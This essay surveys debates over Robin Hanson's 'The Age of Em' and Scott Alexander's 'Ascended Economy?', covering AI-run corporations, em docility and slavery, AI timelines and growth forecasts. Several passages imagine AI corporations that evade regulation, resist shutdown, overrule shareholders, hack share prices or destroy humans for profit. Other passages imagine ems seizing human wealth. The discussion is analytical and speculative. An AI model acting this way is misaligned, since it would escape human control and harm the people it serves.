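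His readers gave him good reasons to doubt it. John Schilling asked which human beings own Harvard, the Girl Scouts or the Catholic Church. Non-profit organisations have directors but no shareholders, and they can own shares in ordinary companies. A dying billionaire who trusted a clever algorithm more than his family could leave it in charge of a foundation. Or human trustees might keep their titles and approve whatever their AI adviser suggested.

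The post allows for a similar case, in which a philanthropist sets up an automated charity to support mathematics research. Then 0.1% of the preferences guiding the economy might be for mathematics and the other 99.9% human. Alexander thinks this would do little harm, because the charity would have only as much power as its share of the money.

But that share might not stay small. Artir, another commenter, argued that a company with an AI shareholder would reinvest the dividends that human shareholders spend, so it would gradually drive human-owned companies out of business. Suppose, for illustration, that all capital earns 5% a year, and that humans spend two percentage points of that while the machines spend nothing. (A commenter put dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 2%.) A machine fund that starts with 0.1% of the wealth would own as much as humanity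 after about 360 years.

A charity that spent its income on mathematics wouldn't grow like this. The danger comes from funds that spend as little as possible, which would also end up with the most money. Artir thought humans might survive by owning land and other resources that the machines had to pay for, or by forbidding machines to own anything.

Companies can also own each other. The commenter gathaung described two friends, Alice and Bob, who each run a company. Each sells 51% of their company to the other's company and 49% to outside investors. Bob's company then always votes to keep Alice in her job, and Alice's company does the same for Bob. An outsider who bought all the remaining shares would be entitled to all the profits of both companies, but could dismiss Alice or Bob only through the courts. If programs held the two jobs, humans would own the companies without controlling them.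 Laws restrict arrangements like this, but gathaung thought a larger network of small holdings could get around them.

Even a simple chain of ownership may give people less control than it appears to. When a reader asked why the rich would hand their power to AIs, Alexander replied that they would give up only the job of chief executive and would keep the stock and the profits. Dan Simon added that shareholders would want to be able to switch off an AI chief executive that put their money at risk. But Deiseach suspected that shareholders might learn how much control they had lost only when they first tried to overrule the AI. By then it could argue that obeying them would be bad for the business.

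Alexander's answer gives a reason owners might stay rich, but it doesn't show that they would stay in charge. Millions of people already hold index funds without any say in how the companies are run.

### Regulation becomes an alignment problem

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and ascended corporations make money for human shareholders as intended. Governments and charities might even give every citizen a few shares. Alexander thinks this would be really good, at least temporarily, but he worries about how the companies would make the money.

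Companies already damage the environment, fund biased science and sue their critics. Alexander argues that this happens because making money is a simple goal, while making money without harming anybody is complicated and hard to measure. Governments try to prevent the harm with rules, but companies look for loopholes or take over the regulators. An ascended corporation would have no ethical qualms unless people programmed them in. Doing so is the problem of AI alignment, which means making an AI pursue what people want, and Alexander calls its solution "Friendly AI". This would turn a political problem that governments handle badly into a scientific problem that he considers really hard.

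Alexander imagines a company that wants to pave over the Amazon. Even if it were programmed to obey local laws and Brazil banned the paving, the company would still want to do it, and a clever enough AI would always find a way around the ban. It might even destroy South America, shareholders included, because its goal is to maximise shareholder value, not to keep the shareholders alive. Or it might hack the stock market and set its own share price, a corporate form of wireheading.

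Dan Simon wondered what these companies could do to humanity that selfish humans couldn't already do to each other. Another commenter, ad, replied that they could wipe everyone out, which a selfish human wouldn't do because he would die too.

Alexander also thinks ascended corporations would be nearly impossible to shut down. He observes that Uber's app already does most of the company's work, and the executives mainly handle things like public relations. If a government banned Uber, somebody could write a similar app that took payment in Bitcoin. The app would keep a little of each fare to pay anyone who supplied its computing power, and perhaps send some profit to the programmer. It would keep running even if the government arrested the programmer. Alexander says the only way to destroy the company would be to arrest every driver and passenger.

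That seems too strong. A commenter, Aaron, pointed out that the government could make Apple and Google remove the app from their stores. Few people would install it another way, and a ride service with few drivers is little use to passengers. Police could also order rides themselves and fine whoever turned up. The example is more convincing for a company that trades only in money or information and doesn't have to meet its customers in person.

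Another commenter asked what the ascended economy added to the ordinary fear of AI, since machines much smarter than us with goals of their own would put us in danger whether or not they ran companies. Murphy answered that the story makes the danger easier to believe. People told about an AI with a harmful goal tend to say that it would be smart enough to realise the goal didn't matter, but they find it quite plausible that an automated chief executive would do terrible things for profit.

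### Enclaves, and a future Alexander doesn't expect

Alexander is surprisingly calm about this at the end of his review on Slate Star Codex. He suggests that the machines' economy might be morally neutral, then imagines humans beside it in "weird Amish-style enclaves", living off their investments with plenty of everything. He ranks this slightly below a future with Friendly AI and well above what we have any right to expect.

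This depends on the machines leaving the enclaves alone. The review takes that assumption from Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees, whom people rarely rob. "Ascended Economy?" casts doubt on it, because a company that would destroy South America for a profit is unlikely to spare a village just because the villagers own shares. Alexander's most hopeful suggestion there is that ascended corporations might agree on a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, though he says only that "maybe it would involve not killing all humans".

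Alexander ends "Ascended Economy?" by saying that a future in which the economy no longer serves people is "nowhere near weird enough" to be the real one. He thinks a superintelligence would more likely emerge in a laboratory through an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves its own design, before anyone could build an economy around it.

Alexander thinks Hanson's own assumptions lead to the ascended economy once human-like ems stop being an important part of the workforce. Those assumptions are that AI is hard to build, that no intelligence explosion comes soon and that the economy grows very fast. Alexander guesses that the first couple of years probably wouldn't be so bad. Researchers might even have a better chance of solving alignment than in a sudden explosion, because they could see the danger coming and many AIs would be approaching superintelligence at about the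 same time. But by then the smartest things in the world would be encrypted companies that nobody could regulate, and he isn't sure people would be able to handle what came next.

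## What reviewers disputed in the forecast

Early reviewers were mostly kind to *The Age of Em*. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times called it "alluring", though she found some of its forecasts old-fashioned, such as male ems preferring females with "youthful good looks". Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, valued it as a "Straussian commentary on the world we actually live in". (The philosopher Leo Strauss looked for messages that authors had hidden in their books.) Hanson collected both verdicts on Overcoming Bias. Anders Sandberg, a futurist and computational neuroscientist, wrote in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that the book was bound to become a classic, partly because it contains so much to disagree with. In *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016) admired its use of social science but found the details "(amply)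 debatable". Hanson thought people who found the book too weird mostly kept quiet, and in *Caplan on Age of Em* he thanked Bryan Caplan for saying in public what others would only think.

### Ems or AI first

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before human-level AI. He allows a century for ems, but in surveys, AI researchers put human-level AI less than fifty years away. Hanson prefers to ask experienced researchers informally how far their own fields have come in the past twenty years. They tell him about 5–10% of the way to human-level ability.

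Alexander reports on Slate Star Codex that Hanson extrapolates from progress of 5% to 10% every twenty years and concludes that human-level AI will take at least 400 years. The 5% rate does give 400 years, but the 10% rate gives 200. So 400 years is the slow end of the range, and it is a minimum only if human-level AI requires even the slowest fields to finish. Either figure puts AI well after ems.

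Alexander complains that Hanson rejects large surveys of AI experts as possibly biased, yet relies on a few enthusiastic futurists for when brain scanning and simulation will be ready and doesn't seem to have asked a single neuroscientist. Alexander also expects AI research to speed up as the economy grows and the field gets more money. Hanson argues in the book that progress usually increases much less than proportionately with funding. Alexander looked up the paper Hanson cites for this and found that it was about government spending on agricultural research and crop yields.

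Alexander then overstates his case by paraphrasing Hanson as saying that the amount of research has no effect on progress. Hanson's actual claim is weaker, and too weak to support his estimate. If the pace of AI progress rose by just 2% a year, for example, the remaining 90–95% would take about 77 to 109 years, roughly as long as Hanson expects ems to take.

Alexander adds that engineers usually build a new technology long before they understand the biological version. They made cars without imitating muscle, and power stations without copying how cells release energy. Hanson can reply that emulation only requires copying the brain, not understanding it, but somebody still has to know which details to copy. A programmer can make a modern computer imitate an old one without simulating every transistor, because the old machine's designers kept its logic separate from its hardware. The physicist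 Richard Jones argued that evolution gave brains no such separation, so an emulation would need a molecularly accurate model of how the brain develops and changes. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that brain scientists find familiar design principles in brains, and that he would rather trust them than a physicist's general scepticism.

The record of brain emulation as of 2016 supported the sceptics. The team at OpenWorm, the leading attempt to simulate a nematode (a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons), was "reluctant to make bold claims" about how closely its model behaved like the animal. Alexander called a $1.3 billion project to simulate a small part of a rat's brain "a legendary failure", though he admitted that politics played a part. Even Sandberg, who has worked extensively on the feasibility of emulation, thought Hanson had put too little effort into making it plausible.

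Computing power was less of a worry. When a reader guessed that one em might need a $100 million supercomputer in 2066, Alexander replied that by 2086 the same job would take "fifty bucks and a laptop". That implies the cost would fall by a factor of two million, halving about once a year for twenty years. Other readers pointed out that ordinary processors had almost stopped getting faster. The commenter Peter Scott answered that a brain does many things at once, so an emulation could use large numbers of slow processors.

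The investor Peter McCluskey was most doubtful of Hanson's assumption that intelligence would remain too hard to understand until ems arrived. A reader of Hanson's *My Caplan Turing Test* argued that the first ems might undermine this assumption. Researchers could change one part of an emulated brain, watch the result, undo the change and try again. Imperfect ems would be useful for such experiments long before anyone could safely employ them. By the time a human-like em was ready for work, the research might have produced more machine-like minds to do the job.

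Alexander suspected that Hanson's preference for ems was partly about storytelling. Hanson had dismissed rapid AI takeover as "a comic book plot", and Alexander thought the description fitted the em scenario better. In Star Wars, for example, starfighters can cross the galaxy but still have human pilots, because audiences want characters they can recognise. Alexander may be right about why people enjoy the book, but that is weak evidence about the order in which technologies will arrive.

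Ten years later, AI seems to be arriving before brain emulation, as Alexander expected. By December 2026, AI systems not copied from brains were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating one would take much more than a wiring diagram.

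For years after the book, Hanson kept to timelines that now look far too long. AI Impacts, a research group, recorded his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from around 2023, quotes him as expecting the next great change in economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries".

### A monthly doubling

Hanson's forecast that the economy will double every month matters even if the workers turn out to be AIs instead of ems. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan called this forecast the book's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Elsewhere, Caplan (2016) wrote that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone a month.

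To support its growth forecast, the book points to earlier jumps in growth and to 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week; if it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks. Caplan saw only "superficial appeal" in this argument. He objected that zoning rules could hold up the new factories. In an economy that doubles monthly, a permit that took a month to approve would delay a factory by a full doubling period. He also argued that governments would resist technologies that threatened them, and that raw materials and good sites would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, everybody would have to wait for humans to do it at human speed.

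Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that somebody could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them and growth took off. Regulation might also delay the start of an em economy, but the book is mainly about what happens afterwards. The first city or nation to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to try. Hanson suspected Caplan would have given manned flight a very low probability in 1850.

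Caplan pointed out that manned flight already existed in 1850. People had been going up in balloons since the 1780s. His more serious answer was that for the economy to double monthly, people would have to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they came, would make the economy double monthly. He predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him, but he didn't cite a poll.

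The one-in-a-million estimate is hard to defend when, on Hanson's figures, growth has already sped up more than fifty-fold twice, though two jumps are very little evidence about the size of a third. One reader of Hanson's reply started from the world's cement output and calculated that two years of monthly doubling would produce enough thin solar cells to surround the sun. The reader meant this as a friendly extension of the book, but it shows how soon such growth would run into physical limits.

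Hanson expects the economy's doubling time to fall from today's fifteen years to a month, while Caplan would be amazed to see it fall even to seven and a half years. Many of Caplan's bottlenecks would prevent the economy from doubling every month but still allow it to double every two years, which would itself be unprecedented.

### Could wages stay high?

The economist Peter St Onge thought Hanson was too pessimistic about wages. An em costs very little to run compared with a human, and St Onge couldn't see the value of an extra worker falling that low, however many workers there were. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that for most of preindustrial history, taboos against having children hadn't stopped the value of an extra worker from being very low.

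That answers Neerav Kingsland's suggestion of a taboo on copying better than it answers St Onge. Pre-industrial workers were poor partly because they shared limited land. Ems would add factories and computers as well as workers, so their productivity might stay high for some time.

But high productivity wouldn't necessarily make ems rich, because it gives employers a strong reason to keep copying them. The copying can continue until extra workers produce much less, or until rising prices for electricity, cooling and land make an em much more expensive to run. Either way, the em's wage ends up close to its running costs. Ems could therefore go on producing valuable work, as St Onge says, and still have little left over, as Hanson says, with the gains going to the owners of the land and power stations.

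### Robot-like workers

Caplan's other main objection was about docility, meaning readiness to serve an owner without resisting or pursuing one's own aims. The book draws on research about ordinary people, but employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life, and why owners wouldn't motivate the copies with pain.

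In July Caplan argued that self-interest would make enslaving ems attractive. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. According to Caplan, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each of them can do. If an owner threatened to kill everyone who fell below the 90th percentile, he would have to kill nine workers in ten. Copying would remove that uncertainty, because an owner could test a few dozen copies under threat of death and then demand the same output from all the others. Owners would also have little reason to fear a rebellion, because they would have selected ems for docility.

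Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine physical labour, and that people who have to be creative or take initiative need other motives. He thought the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people today, whom nobody motivates with torture. Caplan objected that the research Hanson relied on covers workers who are free to quit, while Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. This is a gap in Hanson's evidence, but a single project with enormous resources doesn't show that the fear helped.

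Hanson read the literature on slavery after Caplan told him to, and wrote up his findings in *The Future of Slavery*. He found that owners used close control and frequent pain mainly for work such as mining, rowing galleys and picking cotton. Slaves in complex jobs usually had more freedom, and some kept part of what they earned and eventually bought their liberty. Debtors have even more freedom, since they mostly choose their own jobs. Hanson thought holding an em's debt or a share of its earnings would give investors most of what they could get from owning it, without hurting its motivation.

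He found no data on slaves and docility. In modern personality research, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. However, according to Hanson's own summary of slave prices in the American South, buyers paid more for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, so they cared about at least one kind of docility.

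In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) said he had no idea what an em was, but he found several mistakes in Robin Hanson's account of slavery. Hanson had written that slaves were about 10% of the population in the American South, but the actual figures ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also said that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen cited interviews in which as many as 10% of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white, and concluded that nobody knows the true number. He added that historians don't treat indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery, and that the South had well-developed credit markets.

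The population figures matter most for the argument about ems. Hanson wanted to show that slaves were a minority even where slavery was common, but in South Carolina they weren't. The point about credit also helps Caplan a little. Hanson had suggested that owners might not have converted slaves into debtors because credit was scarce, though he thought it more likely that close control was profitable on plantations. If credit was plentiful, the second explanation looks stronger.

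Hanson's best argument against em slavery is that the first ems would be volunteers, which doesn't depend on the American South. He expects the first scans to destroy the brains they copy, so the first ems would be successful people who had agreed to die to become ems. They would be unlikely to agree if they expected to be enslaved. Unless Caplan thinks people would be killed and scanned against their will, the first ems must come from people who trust the law to protect them. But that protection might not last. Hanson expects scans of promising young children soon afterwards, and children couldn't negotiate for themselves. He also concedes that if the law ever allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job that slaves did best.

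Hanson and Caplan then tried to describe each other's views. Hanson wrote in *My Caplan Turing Test* that Caplan sees sympathy as a huge influence on society and thinks it protects workers today. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan agreed, and predicted that people would treat ems worse than animals and more like characters in a video game. He added that docile slaves are more profitable because owners spend nothing on frightening them. Hanson replied on 28 July that docility would be an overriding priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and that free workers would then have a large advantage. This argument works against a world of rebellious slaves, but unless docility itself makes workers worse, it is weaker against Caplan's world, where owners could choose one docile person and make a billion copies.

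### An audit of five pages

On Econlib, Caplan had ranked the book at the 99th percentile or higher for its number of forecasts, but only at the 20th percentile for their accuracy. Hanson thought most of the book would hold up even if he was wrong about docility, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and commented on 23 passages. He wasn't sure how to score them, but thought that Hanson was "only 80% wrong", down from his earlier estimate of 90%.

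Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four passages, two because he thought Caplan had misread them, one because Caplan couldn't judge it and one because he and Caplan disagreed only about a word. Caplan rejected 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those rejections came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. Without that belief, Hanson wrote, Caplan would have found him only 31% wrong.

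Both totals depend on generous scoring. Getting close to Caplan's 80% requires counting against Hanson all four passages that Hanson set aside and three that Caplan called "very vague, but ok", which gives 19 out of 23, or 83%. Hanson gets 31% by assuming that Caplan would have accepted all six passages about docility if he had imagined the ems as more human. Without those six, Caplan rejected 6 of the other 13, or 46%.

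The audit could only measure how often one economist agreed with another, but it showed how much of the forecast depends on how docile ems would be. Caplan doubted that robot-like ems would form clans, argue with each other or invent excuses for missing work. He also thought they would own nothing, while Hanson expects them to acquire most of the world's wealth.

### One fear of competition

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson wrote that he wasn't surprised when people outside economics, such as Alexander, were terrified of competition, but he was surprised to find the same attitude in Caplan, a libertarian economist. By his account, both men believe that competition tends to produce something like hell and that only special circumstances have prevented it so far. Wages are high today because machines can't easily replace people. Once factories can make substitutes for workers, both men expect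 competition to select the most productive ones, which they think will have hardly any inner life.

Alexander and Caplan both make that prediction, but they expect employers to use different methods. Alexander expects them to drug and edit ordinary ems, while Caplan expects them to pick docile people and threaten them. Alexander fears this future, but Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious. He calls his own scenario "a great outcome", in which humans are rich and safe and ems feel no more pain than paper in a shredder.

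Hanson saw productivity as the core of the disagreement and ended the post by promising to deal with it in his next one. He returned to the subject in his addition of 28 July, but only repeated that docility doesn't seem to describe today's most productive workers.

### Would ems rob their creators?

Caplan thinks that if ems are as human as Hanson says, their creators are in danger. Ems live through so much time in one calendar year that, if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, Caplan put the risk for that year at around 40%. That figure is consistent with 100 generations, since 0.995^100 is about 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of a seizure.

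A hundred generations seems high, however. At 25 years to a generation, the thousand years that a typical em lives through in a calendar year are only 40 generations, which puts the risk at about 18% over one calendar year and 33% over two. The 0.5% risk per generation is also only a guess. Caplan thought the risk would grow with time, because ems would soon develop an identity of their own and would vastly outnumber a class of rich humans who no longer contributed anything.

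Hanson replied that Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for reassurance. Hanson said he had only suggested that ems might leave humans alone if both relied on the same laws and banks and still had social ties, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan wrote back, "Never mind 'guarantees'", and asked whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why.

Caplan and Hanson debated at the Soho Forum in New York in October 2016. Hanson defended the proposition that robots will eventually "dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages". Caplan (2016) complained afterwards that Hanson had retreated to a very weak sense of "dominate", in which tractors already dominate farming but Mark Zuckerberg doesn't dominate Facebook. Caplan also reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation.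 Hanson wrote in the comments that he had meant to say at most 30%, and wasn't sure what he had said. Even with 30% as an upper limit, the danger is far greater than most retirees face.
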